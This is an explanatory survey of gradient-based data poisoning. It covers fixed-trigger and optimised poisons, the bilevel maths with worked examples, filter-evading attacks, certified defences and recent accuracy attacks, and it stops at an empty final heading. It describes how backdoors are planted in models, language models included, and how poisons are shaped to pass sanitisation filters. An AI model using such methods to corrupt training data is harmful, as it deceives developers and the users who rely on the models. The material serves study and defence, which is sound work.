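# Gradient-based data poisoning: how it works, whether filters catch it, and whether it can plant backdoors

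## What data poisoning is and how poisons are made

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that a machine-learning model trained on the data misbehaves. Each added or altered example is called a poison. The attacker needs no access to the finished model and often no contact with its developer, because many training sets consist of text and images that programs collect from the public web, where anyone can post material.

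NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case of data poisoning to 2006, when the target was software that learned to recognise computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned a spam filter's training data with spam padded with words from legitimate mail, which made the filter block legitimate mail too. In 2016 Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay after less than a day because users had taught it to make offensive statements.

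People wrote those poisons by hand. An attacker can also compute a poison by repeatedly making small changes in whatever direction best serves the attack. This is called gradient-based poisoning because it finds that direction using gradients, the same mathematical tool used to train the model.

### How a model learns from examples

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class. During training, a loss function measures the network's error on labeled examples. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training adjusts the parameters to make the total loss over all the examples small.

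The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss, ∇L(θ), records for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, write one step as

θ(τ+1) = θ(τ) − η ∇L(θ(τ)),

where τ counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and training repeats the step many thousands of times.

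The total loss is a sum over examples, so its gradient is also a sum, and each example pulls the parameters in its own direction. The training procedure does not distinguish clean examples from planted ones. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that common loss functions give more weight to examples the model predicts badly. With cross-entropy, the loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability the network gives to the example's label, and the pull on that label's score has size 1 − p. An example with p = 0.99 pulls with a force of 0.01, while one with p = 0.01 pulls with a force of 0.99, which is 99 times as strong. A few badly predicted examples can therefore outweigh many that the network already predicts well.

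Large networks can also fit almost arbitrary training data, so they can usually learn a few poisons and still give correct answers on other inputs. This makes narrow, hidden changes easy but general damage hard. Turner and colleagues note that attacks on overall accuracy have mostly worked against simple models, since an expressive network can memorise the outliers without changing its other predictions.

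In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed roughly the same, although the largest training set was more than forty times the size of the smallest. A large clean dataset does not seem to dilute the poison as one might expect.

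### What the attacker wants, and how the poison is made

Discussions of poisoning often run together two questions: what the attacker wants from the model, and how the attacker produces the poisons.

Attackers have pursued three goals. The first is to lower the model's overall accuracy so that nobody can rely on it. NIST classifies this as an availability attack and observes that developers can usually detect it, because the damage shows up in ordinary performance figures. The second is to cause a single wrong prediction. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a luggage scanner poisoned to pass one particular bag as safe. The scanner works properly in every other case, and the attacker does not alter the bag's image. The third is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attacker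 has to act twice, first on the training data and later by adding the trigger to an input, but does not need to decide in advance which inputs to attack.

Papers on data poisoning use the word "backdoor" in different senses. Geiping and colleagues describe their attack as in effect a backdoor that one specific image sets off. It is not a backdoor by the definition just given, because the image contains no trigger that could be moved to another image.

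The simpler way to make poisons is to follow a fixed rule, such as pasting a particular patch on a picture and changing its label. The attacker can apply the rule to any example without consulting a model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used this method against face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. In one of their attacks, five poisons in a training set of about 600,000 images were enough to make the system identify a chosen face image, and near-copies of it, as the person the attacker had picked. They also call this a backdoor, though the key that triggers it is the photograph itself.

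Alternatively, the attacker can use optimisation, starting from an ordinary example and calculating how small changes to it would affect the trained model. The exact calculation contains the victim's whole training run as a sub-problem, so practical attacks approximate it. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify one picture of an otter as a dog. The crude method is to add that picture to the training set with the label "dog". In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues instead alter pictures of dogs very slightly, until training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would. The otter picture never enters the training set. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapted the same principle to backdoors whose trigger is absent from the training data.

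Optimised poisons predate deep learning's dominance. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, traces the approach to a 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, a classical kind of classifier. That attack moved its poisons along a gradient to raise the model's error on clean data.

| What the attacker wants | Poison made by a fixed rule | Poison made by optimisation |
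|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | Random label flipping | Biggio's 2012 attack on support vector machines |
| One wrong prediction | The single-image attack of Chen and colleagues | Witches' Brew |
| A backdoor | BadNets | Sleeper Agent |

BadNets and Witches' Brew differ in both goal and method, so comparing them cannot show what optimisation adds. Only a comparison within a row, where the goal is the same, can show that. Some attacks also fall between the columns. Turner and colleagues optimise the picture and then paste a fixed patch on top. Label flipping also has an optimised version, in which the attacker searches for the labels whose change would do the most harm. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, so the known methods find a good one instead.

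Cinà and colleagues write that optimised poisons can be stronger and harder to detect than fixed triggers, but take more computation to make. Their generalisation is plausible for stealth but less well supported for strength, judging by the results of the simplest attack.

### BadNets, the standard fixed-trigger attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, first tried their attack on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, a spot that is always dark in the clean images. They gave the copies a label of their choice and added them to the training set. Then they retrained an ordinary network, which had reached 99.5% accuracy without the attack.

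They tested all ninety ways of making the model read one digit as another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model failed to give the attacker's chosen label to at most 0.09% of images with the bright pixel. A harder variant, in which the trigger had to make the model read every digit as the next one up, still worked on more than 99% of triggered images. This last figure is an attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

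The attack works because training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. A picture of a 7 with the label 8 has a high loss, so it has a large effect on the parameters. The network lowers that loss by relying on the pixel, which appears in every poison and in no clean image, rather than on the digit's strokes, which thousands of clean examples tie to the label 7. Since no clean example contradicts the association, the network gradually learns to treat the pixel as overwhelming evidence for the attacker's label. Gu and colleagues examined the trained network and found filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the trigger.

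Turner and colleagues tested the attack without wrong labels by pasting the patch only on images that already belonged to the attacker's class. The attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network could classify the patched images by their content, so training did little to make it rely on the patch. The standard attack therefore depends heavily on wrong labels.

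Gu and colleagues then poisoned a traffic-sign detector, using a trigger about the size of a sticky note. Depending on the trigger's design (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), the detector classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned detector. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might well have noticed by checking each class separately. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

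BadNets went beyond pure data poisoning. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hands the whole training job to a dishonest contractor, and in some runs they adjusted the training settings as well as the data. Chen and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who could only add examples and knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set. About 50 poisons carrying a common pattern, again among some 600,000 images, still gave success rates above 90%. So a fixed rule can be very effective with very few poisons, at least when nobody inspects the data.

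Language models can be poisoned in much the same way, with the response taking the place of the label. In an example from *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a short phrase stating the year, and each poison pairs a prompt containing that phrase with a refusal to help.

### Label flipping and clean-label poisons

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not the examples themselves. Flipping labels indiscriminately lowers accuracy, although NIST warns that the attacker may need to poison a large percentage of the training set. An attacker can also make the model get one chosen input wrong by adding several copies of that input to the training set with the wrong label. Attackers compute poisons mainly because they can't always insert mislabeled examples.

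An attacker often cannot get mislabeled images into the training data. The developer may assign the labels, or a reviewer may notice a truck labeled "bird". Automated filters can also look for wrong labels. A clean-label poison avoids these problems by keeping the label that a careful human would give it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who leaves such images online and waits for a data-collecting program to pick them up. The attack can proceed even though an annotator then labels the images correctly.

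NIST defines the term a little differently, as poisoning in which the attacker doesn't control the labels. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files but antivirus software labels them. The two definitions usually cover the same attacks, but they differ when an attacker who could have changed the labels keeps them correct to avoid detection.

### What the attacker may change and know

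An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the attacker's limits. One limit is the poison budget, the number or share of training examples that the attacker may change. Geiping and colleagues usually allow less than 1%, and they succeeded with 0.1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In their main tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Souri and colleagues use 1% of the training images, or 500 of 50,000. The findings of Souly and colleagues suggest that the count matters as well as the share.

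Image poisons also have a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change on a scale of 0 to 255. A pixel of value 128 must stay between 120 and 136 if ε = 8, or between 112 and 144 if ε = 16. The bound applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker may alter every pixel in the image as long as none changes by more than ε. Keeping ε small approximates the real requirement, which is that a person would still see the same thing and give it the same label. The patches in BadNets are not subject to this bound, because they replace the pixels beneath them.

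The last limit is knowledge, which papers usually grade in three levels:

- **Full knowledge (white-box).** The attacker knows the training data, the architecture (the network's layout) and the training settings. NIST regards this as a strong assumption, useful mainly for testing defences against the worst case.
- **Known architecture only (grey-box).** Geiping and colleagues start here. Their attacker knows the layout of the victim's network but not its random starting parameters, nor how training will shuffle and crop the images.
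- **Unknown model (black-box).** The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, computes poisons on that, and hopes they transfer. Souri and colleagues test this case too.

Definitions of these labels vary. NIST also uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the model's parameters but not the training data, which is what Shafahi and colleagues assume. That assumption is fairly plausible, because many developers build on public, pretrained networks. Elsewhere in AI security, "black-box" often means that the attacker can send queries to the model and see its answers, as *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it. A poisoner who acts before training has no trained model to query. The attacker's knowledge also matters far more for optimised poisons than for fixed triggers, since pasting a patch requires no model.

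### Two meanings of "heuristic"

Some writers use "heuristic" for hand-designed triggers, as opposed to poisons produced by optimisation. Others use it for any shortcut that replaces the exact optimisation. Geiping and colleagues use it in this second sense for feature collision, the method of Poison Frogs, which alters an image until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. Souri and colleagues also use it for their own method, saying that the exact problem is intractable for deep networks and so they must use heuristics to optimise the poisons. In this second sense, nearly every gradient-based attack on a deep network is heuristic, so the word no longer distinguishes these attacks from hand-designed ones such as BadNets.

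From here on, "heuristic" describes only poisons made by a hand-written rule. Feature collision, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent count as optimised, however rough their approximations, because each uses a gradient to determine what goes into the poison.

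## The mathematics of an optimised poison

To compute a poison exactly, an attacker has to solve the victim's training problem as part of their own. This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose objective depends on the solution to another.

Write x for the part of the poison that the attacker can change, such as the pixels of an image, and keep the label fixed. Let L(θ, x) be the total training loss over the clean examples and the poison, and let A(θ) measure how well the parameters θ serve the attacker. In an attack on overall accuracy, A could be the model's loss on a set of ordinary test examples. The attacker wants to

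maximise A(θ\*(x)) over x, where θ\*(x) is the θ that minimises L(θ, x).

Trial and error would mean retraining the model for every candidate poison. The gradient of A with respect to x would give the direction to move every pixel at once, but x affects A only through θ\*, and for most models there is no known formula for θ\*(x).

The implicit function theorem gives the gradient without such a formula. At the minimum of the training loss, the training gradient is zero:

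∇θL(θ\*(x), x) = 0.

This stays true as x moves, because θ\* moves with it. Differentiating with respect to x gives

∇x∇θL + H · dθ\*/dx = 0,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If H has an inverse, then

dθ\*/dx = −H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL,

and by the chain rule

dA/dx = −(∇θA)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇x∇θL.

The term ∇x∇θL measures how a small change in the poison x changes the loss gradient with respect to the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that change into a shift in the trained parameters, which is large where the loss surface curves gently and small where it curves sharply. ∇θA measures how much that shift helps the attacker. The attack takes a small step in x along the resulting gradient, retrains the model, and repeats.

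### A worked example

Suppose the model is a line through the origin, y = θx, and least squares fits it to the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). The fit is perfect, with θ = 1. An attacker who wants to flatten the line adds one poison, (x, −1). For a line through the origin, the least-squares θ is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², so

θ = (5 − x)/(5 + x²).

At x = 1 this gives θ = 0.667. With half the squared error as the loss, H = 5 + x² = 6 and the mixed derivative is 2θx − y = 2.333, so the general formula gives dθ/dx = −2.333/6 = −0.389. Because this is negative, the attacker can flatten the line further by raising x. At x = 3, θ is down to 0.143.

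The best poison with this label is at about x = 10.5, where θ = −0.048. An attacker who starts at x = −1 will never find it, because dθ/dx is positive there. The gradient therefore leads to ever lower values of x, and θ falls towards 0 without reaching it. Gradient methods find a good poison near the starting point, but it may not be the best one.

### From support vector machines to machine teaching

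*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derived this gradient for a classifier that separates two classes with a boundary. Only the training points close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine where it lies. As long as the same points determine the boundary, it moves smoothly as the poison moves, and the attacker can calculate how. The attacker copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's label, and adjusts the copy in small steps.

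In their example runs on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image with a flipped label and no optimisation did much less harm, so the gradient steps caused most of the damage here. The training sets were tiny, and the results varied widely between runs. Biggio and colleagues also had to limit how far the poisoned image could move from the real data, because the attacker's objective had no maximum when the boundary was linear.

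*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) puts such attacks into one general form. The attacker minimises the sum of two terms, one for how far the trained model is from the desired one and one for how much the data had to change. The idea comes from machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples so that a student learns a particular lesson. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts as the teacher and chooses data that teaches the model something harmful.

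The best attack depends on how effort is measured. One of their datasets records how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to the data falls by 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the attack that takes the least effort alters every year a little, but if effort is the sum of absolute changes, it alters a single year at the end of the record by a lot, which an analyst could easily spot.

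Mei and Zhu also compared optimisation with a simple rule that changed each data point just enough to fit the attacker's desired model. They used data about 1,600 wines, and the attacker's goal was to make alcohol look like the only feature related to quality. Both methods succeeded, but the optimised attack needed an effort of 370, compared with 515 for the rule. Because both methods had the same goal, this is a fair test of what the gradient adds, and it shows a moderate gain.

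Mei and Zhu's method needs data that can change continuously and a convex training loss (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips). They believed that the attack on support vector machines was also a convex problem, in which case gradient descent would find the best attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, report that Mei and Zhu later told them this was a mistake.

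### Why deep networks are harder

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian H has p² entries, and inverting it takes time proportional to p³. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a small image network with about 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and fill roughly 800 gigabytes. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

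The attacker can avoid storing H by approximating the only quantity needed, the product of H⁻¹ with one vector, through repeated multiplication of H by other vectors. But the derivation also assumed that training had reached a point where the gradient is zero, and training of deep networks usually stops earlier. The loss surface has many low points, and the random starting parameters and the order of the examples affect which one the training approaches. So θ\*(x) is not a well-defined function, and H may have no inverse.

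Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the minimum with the result of a fixed number of training steps, T. Each step is an explicit formula, so the chain rule applies to all of them without assuming that training has finished. This is called unrolling. In the least-squares example, with x = 1, a starting value of θ = 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, dθ/dx is −0.100 after one step, −0.300 after three and −0.368 after five. Full training gives −0.389, so the sign is correct after one step and the magnitude reaches about 95% of its final value after five.

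Ordinary unrolling has to store the parameters from every step. Back-gradient optimisation avoids this by running gradient descent in reverse, recovering the earlier parameters from the final ones. Using this method, an attacker who controlled 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear spam classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%.

Ten poisons among 1,000 training digits barely changed the deep network's error. In the same setting, optimised poisons raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%. Back-gradient optimisation made the calculation possible for a deep network, but it did not produce an effective attack in this small test.

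### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached a similar formula from a different question: how would a trained model change if one training example counted for slightly more? Let R(θ) be the average training loss over n examples, and give an example z a small extra weight w. The new minimum satisfies

∇R(θ) + w ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0,

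where ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z alone. Differentiating with respect to w and setting w = 0 gives

dθ/dw = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ),

where H is now the Hessian of R. Adding one new example corresponds to w = 1/n, so the parameters should move by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ). Multiplying by the gradient of the loss on a test example then predicts the change in that loss.

Koh and Liang predict the effect of altering an example by shifting weight from the original to the altered version. For a small alteration δ, the parameters move by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇x∇θℓ · δ. This is the implicit gradient again, but its use as a forecast is new. The attacker can estimate the effects of many possible changes from one trained model, without retraining.

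The least-squares example shows that the forecast is accurate only when the poison adds little curvature, because the forecast ignores that curvature. The clean data have a total curvature of 5. A poison at (1, −1) has a gradient of 2 at θ = 1, so the predicted change is −2/5 and the predicted θ is 0.6, close to the true value of 0.667. A poison at (3, −1) has a gradient of 12, so the predicted θ is −1.4, but the true value is 0.143 because this poison raises the total curvature from 5 to 14. One ordinary example among thousands adds almost no curvature, but an extreme one can add a lot, and attackers have reason to use extreme examples.

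Koh and Liang tested the forecasts on handwritten digits by removing training examples one at a time and retraining a simple linear classifier. The forecasts closely matched the actual changes. The theory assumes a strictly convex loss at its exact minimum. For networks whose training stops short of a minimum, they fit a convex quadratic to the loss around the stopping point and apply the formula to that.

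Later attacks mostly use two other approximations. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent use gradient matching, which only makes the poisons' training gradient point in the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's goal. Metagradient methods differentiate through the whole training run.

| Method | What stands in for the victim's training | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | A few training steps | Misses effects that build up later |
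| Influence functions | A bowl fitted around one trained model | Fails for large changes and far from a minimum |
| Gradient matching | The direction of a training step | The match may fade as the parameters change |
| Metagradients | Every step of a complete run | The victim's run may differ from the attacker's |

Metagradients are the most accurate of the four methods but need the most computation. With all four, the attacker usually computes the gradient on a surrogate model, so even an exact gradient may differ from the target model's.

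### A filter becomes a constraint

Now give the defender in the least-squares example a filter that rejects any point whose y differs from the clean line by more than 1. The poisons at (1, −1) and (3, −1) miss the line by 2 and 4, so both fail. The attacker can respond by choosing y as well as x. The lowest y that the filter allows is x − 1, and with it

θ = 1 − x/(5 + x²).

This is smallest at x = √5, or about 2.24, where θ = 0.776. The poison is then on the edge of the permitted region. An attacker free to choose y could have made θ as low as they liked without the filter, which limits the damage to a slope about 22% too low.

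An attacker who knows the filter's rule can treat it as one more constraint in the optimisation. Whenever a gradient step takes the poison outside the region the filter permits, the attacker moves it back to the nearest permitted point and continues. The filter's protection depends on how much harm poison inside that region can do, which defenders can try to calculate.

### An upper bound on the damage

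In the example, no permitted poison can raise the squared error on the clean data above 1. The clean line has no error on the clean points and misses any permitted poison point by at most 1, so its total squared error on the poisoned data is at most 1. Training picks the line with the smallest total, which must also be at most 1, and the clean points' share can't exceed that total. The best attack causes an error of 0.25. The bound is higher partly because it counts the poison's own error as damage.

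Steinhardt and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method for real datasets. Let α be the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. For any parameters θ, the loss that an attacker can cause is at most about

U(θ) = average clean loss at θ + α × the largest loss at θ on any point that passes the filter.

The defender minimises U over θ without guessing the attack. At each step, the method also finds the most harmful permitted point, and together these points form a strong candidate attack. If this attack does nearly as much harm as the bound allows, the bound is tight.

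The first test used an idealised filter that knows the true centre of each class and removes points too far from it. On two easy image tasks, telling the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, the attacks added poisons equal to 30% of the clean data. No attack tried pushed the error above 4%, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews were much easier to attack. With only 3% poison, the error in judging whether a review was positive rose from 12% to 23%, even though every poison had passed the filter. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives the attacker many ways to alter the data without being filtered out.

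A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. At 5% poison or less, the digits were still safe. At 30%, the attacker could move the filter by shifting the estimated centres, and the error on the digits reached 40%.

The bound is approximate and requires a convex loss, which excludes deep networks. It also requires that performance on the training data be close to performance on new data, and that the filter not discard clean examples that matter. Because the calculation needs a clean copy of the data, Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a tool for assessing filters in advance rather than a guarantee for a deployed system.

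### Attacks that optimise subject to the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied the same constraint from the attacker's side. Their defender chooses one of five filters, which measure distance from the class centre, distance along the line between the two centres, training loss, distance from the nearest neighbours, or fit to the main patterns in the data. Each filter removes the most suspicious 5% of each class. The attacker adds at most 3% poison without knowing which filter the defender will use, so an attack is judged by the error it causes under the most effective of the five.

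A few poisons barely move the class centres, so the attacker can treat the two filters based on centres as fixed constraints. The other three filters depend more on individual points, so the attacker places the poisons close together. A point with several near neighbours no longer looks isolated, and a model trained on many similar points fits them. Koh and colleagues proved that this clustering need not weaken the attack. For common linear classifiers with two classes, if the permitted regions are convex, copies of two distinct points, one per class, can achieve anything a more varied set of poisons can. The attacker adds a little random noise to the copies so that the defender cannot simply delete duplicates.

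One of their attacks follows the influence gradient and moves each poison back into the permitted region after every step. A faster one first sets the bad parameters that the victim model should end up with, then looks for permitted poisons whose training gradient exactly cancels that of the clean data at those parameters, so that training does not move the model away from them. On a set of Enron emails, the faster attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while the influence attack took 286 minutes.

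With 3% poison, their attacks raised the error of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and the error on film reviews from 12% to 29%. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed against them. An influence attack that kept its poisons within the permitted region but left them scattered raised the error on the emails to no more than 10%. Gradients alone were therefore not enough to get past the filters, and the attacker also had to build the filters into the optimisation and coordinate the poisons.

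The influence attack had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7, which agrees with the earlier bound. The results on text somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because the attacker knew the clean data, the training method and the test set, and the victim models were linear classifiers. Each poisoned email was a list of word counts that need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so a human reader might have caught emails that the filters missed.

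### Guarantees from training on separate partitions

A defender can also limit each poison's effect without trying to recognise poisons. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and has the models vote on every input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example's content. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, one model and at most one vote.

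Suppose eleven models vote on a picture, with eight votes for "cat" and three for "dog". An attacker who adds two poisons can change at most two votes, which leaves "cat" ahead by six to five. Three poisons could reverse the result. In general, the number of added poisons a prediction is guaranteed to withstand is half the gap in votes between the two leading classes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part of the training data and may add the new one to another, so the guarantee here covers only one altered picture.

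Unlike the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues, this proof applies to deep networks and assumes nothing about how the data are distributed or how the attacker computes the poisons. It does require training to be deterministic, so that the same part of the data always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the examples and fixing the random numbers. The proof guarantees only that a limited number of poisons cannot change a prediction, not that the prediction is correct.

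*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the same guarantee covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If the vote on a triggered picture has a wide enough margin, the poisons cannot have changed the outcome.

The drawback is that each model trains on little data. A guarantee against 500 added poisons needs a gap of 1,000 votes, and so at least 1,000 models. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, each model would get at most 60. That is enough for simple digits, and Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On the harder CIFAR-10, they could certify half of the images against only nine insertions, which is equivalent to four altered images. Sleeper Agent alters 500.

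Later work, notably *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), has improved the certificates. But according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, voting over partitions is already within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as any method could. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

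## Experiments on lowering a model's overall accuracy

Optimised poisons could badly damage simple classifiers by 2012, but for about another decade they did little harm to neural networks. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven attacks on overall accuracy and found that most had targeted linear models or support vector machines that choose between two classes. They judged Muñoz-González and colleagues' attack on neural networks ineffective because it had lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That judgement fits the deep network in the Muñoz-González study but is too harsh for the attack on the small spam network, whose accuracy fell far more.

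Optimised poisons can damage a simple model much more than random label flips. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats and added poisons equal to 40% of the clean data. Random label flips lowered its accuracy by about 3% of the original value, while the optimised attack of Steinhardt and colleagues lowered it by about 18%. Hong and colleagues then tried gradient clipping, a defence that limits how much any one example can change the parameters. The best limit cut the accuracy loss from label flips to about 1%. Clipping did not help against the optimised attack, and a tight limit raised the accuracy loss to about 22%.

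Neural networks held up better, possibly because attackers solved the optimisation problem badly or because no small set of poisons makes training produce a bad model.

### Gradient Cancelling

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) investigated both possibilities in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Their attack from the year before, with 3% added poison, had lowered a small MNIST network's accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points while moving its parameters by 74% of their original size. When they edited the parameters directly, a change of 50% lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. Very bad models therefore lie fairly close to the good one, and the hard part is getting training on poisoned data to produce them.

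Gradient Cancelling splits the attack into two steps. First, the attacker takes a model trained on clean data and changes its parameters directly, in the direction that raises its loss, until it performs badly. The attacker can't install these parameters in the victim's model, but they serve as a target. In the second step, the attacker keeps the target θ fixed and adjusts the poisons by gradient descent until

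g_clean(θ) + α g_poison(θ) = 0.

Here g_clean and g_poison are the average training gradients on the clean data and on the poisons, and α is again the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. At θ the two gradient terms cancel, so training that arrives there stops. The second step takes little compute because it needs no retraining. But the equation does not guarantee that training from a random start will reach θ. Koh and colleagues had used the same idea in their faster attack on linear classifiers. Lu and colleagues used target parameters that perform much worse and extended the attack to deep networks.

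Some targets are out of reach for any small set of poisons. Take logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, and let t be the model's score for a poison's own label, which is positive if the model classifies the poison correctly. The poison pulls the parameters outwards, away from zero, with strength

t / (1 + eᵗ).

The pull is close to zero when t is large, because the model already fits the poison, and it reverses when t is negative. The maximum is 0.278, at t = 1.28. A bad target misclassifies many clean examples, and those pull inwards. If their average inward pull is 0.1, then α must be at least 0.1/0.278 = 0.36, whatever poisons the attacker uses. Least squares has no such maximum, so in the earlier example a single poison with an unrestricted y could make the slope as low as the attacker wanted.

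For neural networks, meeting the corresponding threshold is necessary but may not be enough. Lu and colleagues estimated thresholds of about 1 to 2.5 for their targets, so reaching a target exactly would take at least about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. These estimates are rough, and the strict bound for ten classes is about a quarter as high, but they found the two-class formula a better guide in practice.

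An attacker who falls well short of the threshold can still do harm. With 3% poison, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 95.0% to 81.2% on CIFAR-10. Raising the poison to 10% lowered accuracy by only another 2.7 points, and adding as many poisons as clean images lowered it by a further 1.9. At 3%, an older attack by the same researchers had lowered accuracy by 5.5 points and a version of gradient matching by 6.0, so the networks had seemed more robust than they were because those attacks were weak.

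The damage also depends on the choice of target. Halving every parameter of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but makes it less confident, and a less confident target needs less poison. With 3% poison on MNIST, halving the target's parameters increased the accuracy loss from 23 to 44 points.

### Metagradient descent

Gradient Cancelling fixes the target before the attacker knows whether training will reach it. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) instead differentiate the trained model's loss with respect to the poisons' pixels, through every step of training. They call the result a metagradient.

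The calculation has to go through the model's states from the last training step to the first. Storing all of them takes too much memory, and recovering them by running gradient descent backwards, as in back-gradient optimisation, introduces rounding errors. The REPLAY algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning training from an earlier saved state. Training must be deterministic for the rerun to produce the same states. For 1,000 training steps, one version of the algorithm holds roughly 20 states at a time and does about eleven runs' worth of training.

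Even an exact metagradient may be useless to the attacker, because it describes only the effect of a very small change to the data. In ordinary training, a slightly larger change can move the parameters in quite a different direction. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training were often infinite, so they looked for training procedures that respond more smoothly. To measure smoothness, they trained a network three times, once on the original images, once with small random changes to 1,000 of them, and once with those changes doubled. Training counts as smooth if most of the parameter movement keeps the same direction when the changes double.

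A few changes to the attacked network made training much smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. The modified network averaged neighbouring values where the standard design takes the maximum, had its normalisation layers in different positions, and divided its final output by ten.

The attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and knew the data and the training procedure but not the test images. In each round, the method trains a new model from random starting parameters, computes the metagradient on a separate set of images, and moves every poison a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker can also change the labels, so these are not clean-label poisons. Accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. That is an average drop of nearly six points for each percentage point of the training data poisoned.

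A real victim has no reason to make training smooth for the attacker, so Engstrom and colleagues also tested the finished poisons on the corresponding standard network. Adding them to its training set lowered its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop they caused in the smooth network.

### The dispute over valid images

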